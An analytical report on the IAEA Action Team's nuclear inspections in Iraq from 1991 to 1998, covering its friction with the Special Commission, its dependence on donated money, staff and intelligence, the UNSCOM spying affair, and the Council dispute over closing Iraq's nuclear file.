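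Perricos's account of who did the work is closer to the truth, at least for the early months. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), the Action Team began with Zifferero, three senior professionals and two clerical staff. It had to borrow almost everyone else. Perricos led the first inspection, whose 35-member team included experienced safeguards staff, and Thorne, a former senior member of the safeguards department, led the fifth.

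This ready supply of inspectors saved time. The first nuclear inspection started on 14 May 1991, about six weeks after the Council adopted resolution 687. The Special Commission began its first chemical inspection on 9 June and its first missile inspection on 30 June, according to the United Nations chronology. Thorne attributes the difference to the IAEA inspectors' experience working together in an established organisation.

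But the Department of Safeguards could not supply all the skills the team needed. Kelley writes that the IAEA had no specialists in gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines used to enrich uranium. The experts on weapons design and nearly all the centrifuge inspectors came from outside.

### Friction between the two bodies

The promised logistical support barely existed when the Action Team needed it. Perricos recalls that the Special Commission consisted of three or four people at the time. It found the first team a very old Romanian airliner and some equally old jeeps that let in the dust. It also sent a senior political officer and one of its commissioners with the team to learn how to run an inspection. Thorne writes in the IAEA's own magazine that the UN staff seemed impressed.

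Ekéus, for his part, thought the IAEA's Board and General Conference were averse to intrusive inspections in general. He admired David Kay, an American on the agency's staff who led the second and sixth inspections, and describes him as brave and almost aggressive. But Kay's intrusive style met strong opposition in IAEA circles in Vienna, and he did not stay long with the Action Team.

Kelley, who saw the relationship from the Action Team's side, calls the friction with the Special Commission "common but not debilitating". The commission insisted on attaching a nuclear expert from New York to every Action Team inspection, but the team had almost complete freedom in the field and chose its own inspection methods. In December 2002 the IAEA renamed the team the Iraq Nuclear Verification Office. According to Kelley, the word "Action" was too reminiscent of the commission's "cowboy" approach.

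The two organisations were still competing for credit decades later. Kreger (2014) reports in *IAEA Iraq Inspections* that Blix, at a panel in Vienna in 2014, praised a new history of the nuclear inspections for correcting an account that the commission and its successor had largely dominated. Blix, Perricos, Thorne and Kelley have as much reason as Ekéus to present their own side favourably.

Some of the trouble came from uncertainty about which body was in charge. The Council had told the commission to assist Blix, which suggests that he led the nuclear work. But Ekéus describes the commission as the "general coordinator", and Kelley calls the IAEA the commission's nuclear "arm". Dillon and Baute, successive leaders of the Action Team, recommend that each body's responsibilities be "precisely defined and devoid of ambiguity". Relations seem to have improved by the inspections of 2002 and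 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* lists a better relationship between the IAEA and the commission's successor, UNMOVIC, among the things that helped inspectors then.

### The second inspection: enrichment equipment on the move

The second inspection, in June and July 1991, shows how designation worked when Iraq was moving the evidence. The first clues came from Tarmiya, which the Special Commission had designated for a short-notice visit during the first inspection. Iraq said that the site made transformers, but the inspectors noticed its enormous electricity supply. Perricos recalls that an American veteran of the wartime atomic bomb project later studied their photographs in Vienna and identified one building for the first stage of uranium enrichment and another for further enrichment.

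Soon after the first team left Iraq, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre. The discs were magnets from calutrons, machines that use a magnetic field to separate the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. Governments also supplied overhead images of an army barracks where Iraq had moved the equipment, and the site was listed for inspection because of these images.

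Iraqi officials refused to let the inspectors into the military camp at Abu Ghraib. When they relented three days later, the equipment was gone. Three days after that, the inspectors arrived unannounced at a second camp, at Falluja, and guards turned them away. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit. Two others drove after it and caught up with nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, some carrying the equipment uncovered. They took photographs while Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. According to Perricos, Commission staff were in the car with the IAEA's inspectors.

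The Council responded on 28 June, the day of the chase. Its President deplored the denial of access and asked the Secretary-General to send a high-level mission to Baghdad. Blix went with Ekéus and the UN's head of disarmament affairs, so the two inspection bodies confronted Iraq jointly. Iraq promised immediate access, including the right to stop and search moving vehicles. The right to search vehicles addressed a weakness in designating sites one by one, since Iraq could load evidence onto lorries while inspectors waited at the gate.

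The mission still reported that Iraq's response about the equipment seen on 28 June fell short of the Council's demands. On 7 July Iraq admitted to a substantial secret enrichment programme and declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. It continued to deny that it had tried to build a weapon.

### The sixth inspection: documents and a car park

The sixth inspection, from 22 to 30 September 1991, produced the proof that Iraq had been trying to build a weapon. Governments had passed on information about two office buildings in central Baghdad. Iraq had declared neither, so inspecting them depended on the Special Commission's power to designate sites. Kelley estimates that about 90 per cent of the inspectors were American, although the Action Team was formally in charge.

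The team entered the first building without notice and found metal trunks full of technical reports. Iraqi officials took the papers away by force and returned them early the next morning with some missing. But a few inspectors had hidden documents on them, including a progress report that identified Al Atheer as the place where Iraq planned to develop and produce nuclear weapons. The returned trunks contained about 1,300 of the 1,574 technical reports that the secret programme is now known to have produced.

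Gallucci, the commission's deputy head, was with the team. He later told The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, that much of the writing was in Arabic, but that he had seen enough weapon design information to recognise the papers as what the team had come to find.

On the second day the inspectors collected more documents at the programme's headquarters and refused to hand them over. Iraqi forces kept the inspectors in the building's car park for four days, while television crews broadcast the stand-off. On 24 September the President of the Council issued a statement on their detention, repeating that the commission was the sole judge of which documents, sites and materials were subject to inspection.

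The inspectors belonged to an Action Team mission, but the Council named the commission as the body that would decide what they could examine. In a confrontation, the Council therefore treated its own subsidiary organ as the political authority over nuclear inspections too. Iraq released the team with the documents after the Council, in a further statement, threatened enforcement action by its members. The IAEA could not have made such a threat, so the inspectors' success depended on the Council being united enough to make it. In October Iraq admitted that it had done research on making a weapon and had built Al Atheer partly for that purpose.

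### What the division of work produced

Between 15 May 1991 and 24 July 1997, the Action Team carried out 30 inspection campaigns. A paper circulated by the IAEA and apparently written by Iraq gives totals of 573 site inspections and 5,057 days of inspectors' work up to July 1997, excluding ongoing monitoring. The average team had 16 inspectors and stayed for eight days.

The Action Team's main programme of destruction, which ended in November 1992, covered three groups of items, by Dillon and Baute's figures:

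- more than 500 tonnes of special aluminium alloys
- some 80 tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong steel that Iraq had bought, like the alloys, for its centrifuges
- more than 2,500 items of equipment

Iraq's main nuclear buildings that had survived the war, particularly at Al Atheer, were demolished under the team's supervision.

Kelley thinks the destruction went too fast. The Special Commission had assumed inspections might take as little as 90 days, and it and the IAEA feared the process could end before they had made Iraq's equipment harmless, so inspectors destroyed some items before anyone had fully examined them. Destroying the centrifuge rotors also destroyed evidence of how Iraq's designs had developed, and inspectors blew up buildings without learning how well the experiments inside had worked. A resolution that sets a date for destruction should therefore leave time to study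 the equipment first.

The work changed in August 1994, when the Action Team set up a Nuclear Monitoring Group that stayed in Iraq almost continuously until December 1998. The team's technical professionals took turns as the group's chief inspector. The commission could still designate additional sites, but the Action Team chose the sites its monitors visited routinely. The commission's nuclear specialists, whose job had been to find undeclared sites, became mainly advisers.

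## Obtaining money, staff and intelligence without depending on the giver

In Iraq, the Action Team used borrowed inspectors and aircraft, and photographs supplied by governments. A treaty agency that accepts a Council task will usually need similar help, because it has budgeted and hired only for its ordinary work. But the governments that provide this help may want something in return.

### Money

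An agency can pay for a Council task from its members' regular dues, from gifts, or from the inspected state's money. In Iraq the Council relied mainly on gifts at first and later made Iraq pay.

In October 1991 Ekéus reported that the Special Commission still had no approved budget and no assurance of adequate money. Donations from governments, matched by frozen Iraqi assets in the United States, kept the inspections running, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a chapter in the history written by UNMOVIC, the commission's successor. Ekéus had to spend much of his time asking for funds. Dillon and Baute write that a lack of money often delayed the IAEA's work too.

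Resolution 986 of 1995 gave the inspectors a steadier income. It let countries buy Iraqi oil and pay the proceeds into a UN account, mainly known for financing humanitarian goods. The Special Commission received 0.8 per cent of the revenue, and Kelley writes that oil money also paid for the Action Team. The commission could now pay for aircraft that governments had lent it. But the money came only after Iraq accepted the arrangement in 1996, and the Council had to reaffirm it every six months, so the inspectors depended less on donors but more on Iraq and the Council.

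In 2001 Dillon and Baute estimated that full nuclear monitoring in Iraq would cost about $10 million if governments stopped giving cash and free help. They did not say what period this covered, and they left out shared services they expected UNMOVIC to fund. Still, an agency needs such an estimate before it accepts a task, because free help hides what the work costs. Dillon and Baute also advised starting inspectors with more money and expertise than they seem to need, then adjusting with experience.

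The IAEA had to find money for a task in Iran that the Council assigned after the agency had drawn up its budget. In July 2015 the Council asked the agency to verify the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Board in August that the work would cost €9.2 million a year. According to World Nuclear News' *Amano seeks extra funding to manage Iran agreement* (2015), about €3 million of this was for the additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access than ordinary safeguards. The other €6.2 million was for checking the commitments specific to the deal.

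Amano did not ask members to raise their dues for 2016. In the IAEA's *Modifications to The Agency's Programme and Budget 2016–2017* (2015), he listed the year's full cost as "unfunded" and left the regular budget unchanged. Donations would have to cover all costs until the end of 2016, and he would consult members about the regular budget for later years. The IAEA announced that the Board had authorised the work and agreed to seek the money.

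The IAEA had little time to find donors. It was already spending €800,000 a month to monitor an earlier interim deal with Iran, and the donations for that work were due to run out by the end of September, about five weeks after the Board met.

Amano's breakdown suggests a fair way to split such costs. The IAEA was already applying the additional protocol in about 120 other countries, so members could reasonably pay for it in Iran through their regular dues. The extra checks existed only because of the deal and the Council's request, so there is a better case for funding them separately.

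The OPCW has a trust fund for its work in Syria. In September 2026 the US representative told the Council that the fund now covered expected costs for 2026 and 2027, citing the OPCW Director General's August report (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). Money already in a fund protects inspectors better than promised annual donations, since a donor who dislikes a finding cannot easily stop the next visit. But expected costs can change. In June 2026 Syria declared another production facility, two storage sites and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents.

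| Case | Source of money | Amount | How long the money was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Gifts and frozen Iraqi assets; from 1996, Iraqi oil sales | 0.8 per cent of oil revenue for the Special Commission; an estimated $10 million for full nuclear monitoring | Six months at a time under the oil arrangement |
| Iran | Gifts until the end of 2016; the regular budget's share after that was still to be settled | €9.2 million a year | In August 2015, about five weeks for the monitoring already under way |
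| Syria | Voluntary contributions to an OPCW trust fund | Expected costs for 2026 and 2027 | Until the end of 2027, if costs stay as expected |

Regular dues protect the agency best, but they let the Council order work that other states pay for, as happened with its referrals to the International Criminal Court. If members refuse to raise their dues, the agency has to take the money for a Council task from its routine work. A fund that donors fill before the work starts is probably the best alternative.

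### Staff on loan

Governments often provide experts through secondment. The expert works for the agency temporarily but keeps a job at home, and the home government may keep paying the salary. Governments seconded and paid almost all of the Special Commission's headquarters staff and inspectors.

UNMOVIC writes that in the early years of secondment, many countries offered the commission their very best people at no charge. Later, governments tended to send less experienced people. The commission often could not get the same inspectors back for a follow-up visit, so new ones spent much of their time learning about the site. Secondment also made it easy to suspect that inspectors were loyal first to their own governments.

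UNMOVIC therefore hired most of its staff on UN contracts. It kept perhaps a third of the Special Commission's experienced staff and trained a reserve of inspectors from more than 50 countries, who became UN employees when it called on them. It could also decline to renew the contract of anyone who performed badly. But UNMOVIC had about two years to prepare for inspections, whereas the Special Commission had a few weeks. An agency that has to start at once will probably have to borrow staff.

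The Action Team was slow to build its own staff. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, calls its original size "perhaps too modest". He told PNNL that it had six or seven members when he joined full-time in 1994, and more than 20 during the 2002–2003 inspections. At the end of 1993 so many people left that only the team's leader provided continuity. The newcomers had to rebuild what their predecessors had known, and they put much of it into databases. By late 2002 Baute was almost the only senior member left from the 1994–1998 inspections, but the databases helped the new team resume work quickly.

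For inspections, the team drew on the IAEA's safeguards inspectors, technical laboratories in member states and sometimes the Special Commission's staff. Kelley writes that nearly all the American inspectors from outside the agency came from intelligence units of the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. From 1992 to 2004, one of the team's two deputy leaders was always on loan from an American laboratory and the US intelligence community, beginning with Kelley himself.

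The United States had offered even more people for the inspections by proposing its Nuclear Emergency Search Team, a group of several hundred specialists with their own aircraft. Kelley says the team was not sent because it was too large and costly, and because an all-American team would not have been credible so soon after a war that the United States had led.

The IAEA did not always choose the people it borrowed. David Kay, the chief inspector in the car-park stand-off of September 1991, recalls in the Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with David Kay* (2000) that governments provided weapons experts for his teams through the Special Commission, and that the IAEA did not know who they were when they arrived. Blix was unhappy about this, but Kay saw no other way to get people who understood nuclear weapons.

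### Who may see weapon designs

The IAEA could not have solved this problem simply by hiring and training more inspectors. Its inspectors typically come from over 100 countries without nuclear weapons, and Kelley writes that they have no formal security vetting. Teaching them to recognise a bomb design could spread the knowledge the agency exists to contain. Kelley considers disseminating such designs a breach of the IAEA Statute.

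The IAEA has relied on a few people from nuclear-armed countries. Libya, which gave up a secret nuclear programme in 2003 without a Council mandate, handed over a set of bomb drawings from Pakistan. Kelley and a French colleague, both trained weapons engineers, had one day to study them. The drawings then went to secure stores in the United States and Britain, though the IAEA still owns them. Secrecy rules allowed the two men to say publicly that the drawings were consistent with a type of nuclear weapon, but not whether the drawings were accurate.

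In the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA looked for a technical way for the agency to verify material from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons worked. Engineers built "information barriers", which let a machine measure an object and give the inspector a result without revealing the secret data behind it. The method was never used because, according to Kelley, the governments judged that the risk of design information leaking to inspectors from other countries was too great.

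Restricting access to a few governments does not guarantee secrecy either. The IAEA gave the full version of Iraq's nuclear declaration only to the Council's five permanent members, because parts of it could have helped others build a bomb. A US Army office later published parts of a draft it had obtained after the 2003 invasion, and the IAEA asked for their removal.

An agency dealing with weapon designs therefore has to depend on a few governments, some of which have vetoes in the Council. It can reduce the danger by borrowing experts from more than one of them, as the IAEA did in Libya. Baute recommends having several experts from different countries in each sensitive field so that one person's bias does not decide the result.

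### Tips and photographs

Inspectors with the right to go anywhere still need to know where to go. The IAEA had no satellites or informants of its own in Iraq, so it depended on tips such as the American photographs that helped its inspectors track the enrichment equipment in 1991.

The United States set conditions on the use of this material. It refused to let Kay's team show the photographs to Iraqi officials, who then denied knowing anything and asked the inspectors to show them what they meant. It also flew a U-2 surveillance plane over Iraq in UN colours. The Action Team had to request flights through the Special Commission in New York, keep the pictures in a safe and make no copies.

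Intelligence was also often wrong. Kay says that the inspections disproved much of what governments believed about Iraq. Kelley writes that by 2002 governments were largely passing on suspicions that inspectors had dealt with about ten years earlier. Baute found that satellite images helped inspectors prepare a visit but could not show whether a building housed nuclear work. He also found that defectors could embellish or invent stories that no one could check. A tip can justify a search, but an agency should not report it as a finding until its own inspectors have tested it.

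The hardest question is whether inspectors should give information back. In the early years, they did. American, British and other intelligence officers briefed them in Bahrain, at a facility called the Gateway, before they entered Iraq and questioned them when they came out. Kay defends this practice, arguing that analysts who see only photographs and intercepted messages get a distorted picture, and that inspectors who correct it will get better tips next time. He says Ekéus told him to go to the Gateway.

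UNMOVIC accepted intelligence from governments but gave none in return. Governments could give it only to the Executive Chairman or to a single office he set up for the purpose. That office could ask questions about a tip and tell governments what kind of information would be useful. UNMOVIC accepted only material relevant to its mandate and tried to confirm each tip from an independent source. It also bought commercial satellite images, which by 2003 could show objects about 60 centimetres across, so that it relied less on what governments chose to show it.

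UNMOVIC admits that the policy of one-way sharing may have discouraged some governments from providing intelligence, and that nobody can tell how much they withheld. Baute reports that the Action Team received much more information after 1995, once governments saw that it was technically strong and careful with secrets, which suggests that inspectors can earn information in other ways than by trading for it. But the team's reports and photographs were going to the Council's permanent members at the time, so this is not a clean test of one-way sharing. Even so, the rule is worth keeping, despite the information it may lose, when the inspected state has reason to fear an attack by the countries providing the intelligence. If inspectors report back to those countries, the state can fairly say that cooperating with inspectors helps an enemy choose its targets.

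### The Special Commission spying affair

The affair grew out of a legitimate problem. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in 1995, and his defection exposed how much the country was still hiding. The Special Commission set up a unit to study Iraq's methods of concealment. Ekéus later told a reporter that he had seen the danger in this, according to a press article archived by the Global Policy Forum. The elite troops who moved the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so spying on the concealment could look like spying on the president.

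Inspectors began to listen to the troops' communications. TIME reported that Scott Ritter, an American inspector and former Marine, persuaded Israel's intelligence service to provide radio scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks. Richard Butler had succeeded Ekéus as chairman, and by the end of 1997 he and his colleagues thought this was becoming too dangerous. They were also struggling with the volume of recordings. At the commission's request, the United States installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio traffic.

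Accusations of American interference in the commission were public by the summer of 1998. On 6 January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used the commission's work to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that the information had helped it choose targets for air strikes in December. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* traces the reports to sources in the office of Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General.

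Annan's spokesman replied the same day, in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). He said Annan had only rumours and no evidence, and that Butler had "categorically" denied the allegations. He also pointed out that the Council, not Annan, was responsible for overseeing the commission, and that the commission had access to secret American intelligence while Annan's staff did not. Annan was therefore in no position to find out what had happened.

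*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the search for weapons. The officials denied working with the commission to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States gave Butler and his American deputy the parts of the intercepted messages that were relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Officials argued that Iraq was to blame because it had used the same organisations to guard its weapons and its leader.

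A more serious report followed on 2 March, when the Washington Post, citing American officials, described a separate operation that had begun in 1996. American technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from the commission's monitoring cameras to its Baghdad headquarters, and had hidden antennas in it that picked up microwave messages between Iraqi military commanders. Springer writes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this operation had nothing to do with the commission's mandate and took place without its knowledge. Annan, Butler and Ekéus all denied knowing about it, and the US government declined to comment directly.

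The two operations call for different precautions. The commission had asked for the radio interception but let the United States keep the recordings and decide which parts to share. An agency can prevent that by insisting on holding all the material itself. The hidden antennas were possible because a government's technicians had installed and operated the commission's equipment. An agency therefore needs its own engineers to inspect what others install.

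The affair badly damaged a commission that was already in trouble. Iraq had stopped inspections in August 1998, the inspectors had left before the December air strikes, and some Council members were already criticising Butler. On 4 February 1999 he announced that he would not seek another term. In March a Council panel led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible and monitoring Iraq only for the Council's purposes. The panel still wanted inspections to continue and, if anything, to become more intrusive. The Council replaced the commission in December 1999.

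### Whether the affair touched the Action Team

The reports of early 1999 concerned the Special Commission's equipment and operations and did not accuse the Action Team of eavesdropping. When Kay's interviewer suggested in 2000 that the IAEA had escaped the accusations made against the commission, Kay agreed but added that people had accused him and other members of his teams of being intelligence agents.

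Those accusations went back to 1991. During the stand-off in the Baghdad car park, Iraq claimed that Kay and the nearly 30 other Americans on his 44-member team worked for the CIA, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership*. The Council rejected Iraq's complaint. But in a letter published by the United Nations, Iraq quoted Ekéus as telling journalists on 30 September that Kay had given Washington important information about the documents before the UN received it. Iraq had an obvious motive for publicising this, but Kelley cites a Los Angeles Times report from the next day whose headline also said the UN had conceded that inspectors passed Iraqi nuclear data to Washington.

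Belonging to a treaty agency therefore did not free the Action Team from the problem. Its inspectors also reported to intelligence officers in Bahrain, and Kelley, who had no reason to exaggerate American influence, writes that the United States had a high degree of control over the team. Being part of the IAEA may have limited the consequences, since the agency had other members, other work and a separate reputation, and the Council kept it in charge of Iraq's nuclear file when replacing the commission.

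### Safeguards and warning signs

An agency is in the best position to demand terms before it accepts a task, while the Council still needs its agreement. It can ask for enough money for a fixed period, held in an account it controls, and start work only once the money is there. It can insist on the right to interview seconded experts, refuse those it does not want, and send home anyone who takes instructions from a government. It can also require governments to share intelligence without getting any in return, and to let it keep everything its equipment records.

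Some dependence will remain. According to UNMOVIC's account, a member state helped provide the encryption system for the inspectors' messages. The inspectors knew that countries with the best codebreakers might be able to read those messages. They accepted the risk because their priority was to keep the messages from Iraq, and building their own system would have been costly and perhaps no safer. An agency can make the same choice, provided it knows which governments may be reading its messages.

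Several warning signs suggest that a giver is gaining control:

- Inspections would stop within weeks if one government stopped paying.
- Inspectors join a mission before the agency knows who they are.
- The same senior post always goes to someone from the same country.
- Some inspectors get intelligence briefings that their team leader does not.
- A government's technicians run the agency's equipment, or its analysts keep recordings that the agency has never seen.

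None of these proves that a government is dictating the findings. The Action Team depended heavily on American staff and intelligence, yet in March 2003 the IAEA told the Council it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq, as Baute recounts. This contradicted one of the main American arguments for the war.

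## Reporting findings and deciding when the work in Iraq was finished

Iraq's oil income depended partly on what the Action Team found. Under paragraph 22 of resolution 687, the ban on buying Iraqi oil would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed the disarmament steps the resolution required. Most Council members knew little about Iraq's nuclear work beyond what the IAEA told them, so governments that wanted to lift the embargo and those that wanted to keep it searched the agency's reports for support.

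### The route from Baghdad to New York

Baute writes that the Action Team reported directly to the Director General. The Director General reported to the Secretary-General, who forwarded the text to the Council with a short covering letter. Blix signed the most important of these reports on 6 October 1997, and the Secretary-General forwarded it two days later. The resolutions gave neither the Secretary-General nor the IAEA Board any right to change the text.

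Council members could also question the inspectors. Garry Dillon, then the Action Team's leader, briefed them on 24 November 1997, and they asked for his notes. In a letter the UN circulated four days later, Iraq responded that the matters Dillon had raised needed no further clarification. Annan (1997) forwarded the notes in *Letter dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President*, along with a reply from ElBaradei, who had just succeeded Blix as Director General. ElBaradei wrote that Iraq had given no basis for its conclusion and that a team would go to Baghdad to pursue the questions.

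The IAEA's own member states were less closely involved in the work. In July 1991 the Board asked Blix to keep it and the General Conference informed of progress, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1995). At first the Board received a detailed account of every inspection. Once inspectors were living in Baghdad, the agency proposed that from January 1995 it would give the details only in its half-yearly reports to the Council and send copies to the Board.

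The Board's copies could be late. Its copy of the October 1997 report is dated 19 November, six weeks after the Council's. During those weeks, the Council threatened Iraq with new sanctions, and Iraq expelled the American inspectors. By July 1998, the gap had shrunk to four days.

The arrangement gave the Director General a freedom he lacks in ordinary safeguards work, where the Board decides whether to report a state to the Council. No government on the Board could delay or soften a report on Iraq. But member states lost the chance to debate the findings before the Council acted, although they were paying for part of the work. Dillon (2002) writes in *L'AIEA en Iraq* that the Department of Safeguards received no compensation for the inspectors it lent. Members could still express an opinion, and a text before the IAEA General Conference in 1998 condemned Iraq for suspending cooperation and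 stressed that the Action Team should keep investigating.

A Director General who reports to the Council may also start seeking orders from it. In August 1998, after Iraq restricted inspections, ElBaradei wrote to the Council's President that the agency was "awaiting instructions from the Council on how to proceed further". The letter appears in the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998). The IAEA Statute forbids the Director General to seek instructions from outside the agency. In ElBaradei's defence, Iraq was refusing access that the Council had ordered, and only the Council could do much about that. But he could have asked what the Council would do about Iraq without asking what the agency should do. The President's reply called Iraq's announcement "totally unacceptable", urged both sides to resume their dialogue, and left ElBaradei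 to decide when to report again.

### Findings without a verdict

Dillon and Baute stress that the Council asked the Director General to report progress on his tasks and never asked him to conclude whether Iraq had complied with its resolutions. He therefore reported only facts and findings and deliberately avoided "value judgements".

The rule is sound because inspectors cannot prove that a country contains no hidden documents or small components, so someone has to decide how much doubt is tolerable. That depends on how dangerous a mistake would be and what it would cost to keep looking, which are political questions. Dillon told the Council that the IAEA's role was to submit factual reports, and that the Council had to decide whether to interpret the facts favourably.

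Cooperation is particularly hard to certify. Dillon later pointed out that states usually cooperate with inspectors until they are asked for something they do not want to give. Inspectors who ask the wrong questions and visit the wrong sites may therefore report full cooperation.

The IAEA left the Council to judge whether Iraq had met the obligations that the Council had imposed. The one exception was Iraq's compliance with its safeguards agreement, which resolution 707 had left the IAEA to determine. The agency makes that kind of judgement about its members anyway.

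An agency can claim too much even when it is only reporting findings. In April 1995 Blix wrote that the IAEA was "confident" it had identified the essential components of Iraq's secret programme and destroyed, removed or disabled them. He added that the programme's scope was "well understood" and that anything still unknown was unlikely to change the overall picture. The agency repeated this assessment to its members on 2 August.

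Later that month, after Hussein Kamel's defection, Iraq admitted that it had started a crash programme in 1990 to make a bomb from its research reactor fuel. It also admitted for the first time that it had run its centrifuge project from a site at Rashdiya, north of Baghdad, and that it had taken its weapon design much further than it had declared.

Blix's statement about Iraq's remaining capability still held after these revelations, because the reactor fuel had already left the country, but his statement about understanding the programme did not. He had warned that Iraq's centrifuge records were missing, but then treated the gap as minor. Inspectors can document what they have destroyed much more reliably than they can estimate the importance of what they have not seen.

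The agency could answer with more confidence when the question was narrow. Earlier in 1995 an anonymous source had supplied five documents that supposedly proved Iraq had restarted its weapons programme. The Council asked the IAEA to investigate. Its experts compared the papers with genuine ones seized in 1991, interviewed the people allegedly involved and took environmental samples. They found terms that Iraqi officials did not use, the wrong layout, and errors in names and titles. In July the agency told the Council that the documents were not authentic. But it kept the full record confidential, so outsiders could not check its reasoning in detail.

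### The October 1997 report

The Council required a progress report every six months. In October 1997 Blix added an overview the Council had not requested, covering all the agency's work in Iraq since 1991. His only explanation in the French edition (UN Security Council, *Note du Secrétaire général*, 1997) is that the agency thought the Council would find it useful.

Blix reported that inspectors now had a "technically coherent picture" of Iraq's secret programme, meaning that the parts they knew about fitted together. Dillon and Baute write that the main plants matched one another in production targets, capacity and technical level. The two electromagnetic enrichment plants, for example, would together have made about 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one bomb of the type Iraq was designing. If Iraq had bought far more uranium than these plants could use, the surplus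 would have suggested that there was another plant inspectors had not found.

Inspectors also checked Iraq's account against what Iraq had buried. They surveyed two sites near Lake Tharthar and nine elsewhere, and most of what they recovered matched Iraq's declaration. But they found much less at Tuwaitha than Iraq claimed to have buried there, which led to a wider search. They also dug up a few undeclared enrichment components at a liquid nitrogen plant.

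Blix reported "no indications" that Iraq had made a nuclear weapon, produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material, or secretly acquired such material. He also saw no sign that Iraq still had the physical means to produce a significant amount. But he gave no absolute assurance, because there was a remote possibility of duplicate plants outside the coherent picture. He called the acceptable level of uncertainty "a policy judgement". He wrote that the investigation had reached "a point of diminishing returns" but that the agency was not "closing the books". The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of its part in the 2003 war, quotes these passages.

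Blix had in effect given a verdict on Iraq's nuclear capability. He had volunteered a summary of six years' work, suggested that further investigation would yield little, and indicated that the remaining questions need not delay full monitoring. The Iraq Inquiry also quotes his memoir, in which he recalls "general agreement" that no significant nuclear disarmament matters were left, only questions to clarify.

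Iraq also had to disclose its weapons programme in full, even if the programme no longer existed, and Blix listed several matters on which it had not done so. The report therefore did not settle whether Iraq had complied. Council members could cite Blix's findings on capability to argue for ending the investigation, or his list to argue for continuing it.

### The questions that stayed open

Blix had listed five unresolved matters. Dillon described them to the Council that November, and the IAEA set out Iraq's later answers in its August 1998 report to members.

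| Question | Iraq's answer by November 1997 | Position by August 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sat on a government committee set up to limit the damage from Iraq's breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty? | Iraq mentioned the committee in May, then denied that it had existed | Iraq still could not provide details |
| Which foreigners had offered help? | An official said he kept a file of offers; Iraq later said the file no longer existed | Iraq had discussed one offer, but the IAEA had not identified the foreigner |
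| Why had Hussein Kamel hidden documents and equipment at a farm? | Iraq said it could not explain his aims | No verifiable explanation |
| What had the programme achieved? | Iraq offered a summary once "the nuclear file is closed" | Iraq had supplied a summary that fitted the IAEA's picture |
| How had Iraq bought equipment since the war? | Incomplete information | Iraq had supplied the information |

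Iraq settled the technical and administrative questions but not those about its intentions. Dillon worried that the committee, which Iraq's deputy prime minister had chaired, might still be directing concealment. He also asked when, if ever, Iraq had given up its ambition to restart the programme. Inspectors could look for relevant documents or orders, but they could not settle this question by searching buildings.

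### The dispute over closing the file

Iraq had begun arguing its case before Blix reported. In September 1997, at Iraq's request, the IAEA circulated to its members *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate.

Russia took up the argument on 23 October, when the Council met to respond to Iraq's obstruction of the Special Commission. Its ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, said that in the nuclear area "the Iraqi dossier can be viewed as closed". He objected that the sponsors of a new resolution refused even to mention the IAEA report. The resolution passed with ten votes, while China, Egypt, France, Kenya and Russia abstained, according to the UN Security Council's *3826th meeting* (1997).

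In late April 1998 Russia proposed a resolution to formally close the nuclear file. France and China backed the draft, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Diamond's *UN Security Council Sets Terms For 'Closing' Nuclear File on Iraq* describes how the United States and Britain resisted. They cited unanswered questions about weapon design, enrichment, and Iraq's purchases and concealment since the war.

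American and Russian diplomats reportedly agreed on a compromise on 12 May. Two days later, the UN Security Council (1998) affirmed in a statement by its President that it intended to let the IAEA concentrate on ongoing monitoring. The Director General first had to report that Iraq had given "the necessary responses to all IAEA questions and concerns".

This brought the Director General close to making the judgment his agency had avoided. He would trigger the change himself if he reported that Iraq had answered everything, but opponents of closure could use any unanswered question he listed, whether or not it mattered for monitoring.

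In late July ElBaradei reported no progress towards documentary proof that Iraq had abandoned the programme. The American ambassador, Bill Richardson, concluded that there was "no reason to close the nuclear file", according to Diamond's *Iraqi Nuclear File Kept Open, New VX Concerns*. On 29 July the United States and Britain stopped the Council from acting on another Russian draft, the Jamestown Foundation reported in *Moscow, Washington at Odds Over Iraq Sanctions* (1998). Iraq suspended cooperation a week later.

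The IAEA had meanwhile tried to make the decision matter less. It used essentially the same techniques for monitoring as for its investigation, and it assumed that Iraq already knew how to build a bomb. Inspectors kept the right to follow new leads and destroy any banned items they found. In an article for the IAEA, ElBaradei wrote that progress meant "shifting gears" rather than ending inspections, and that "no indication" was not the same as "no existence". In *Letter dated 7 October 1998 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President*, Annan (1998) passed on ElBaradei's assurance that a Council finding of compliance would leave the agency's work in Iraq "largely unaffected".

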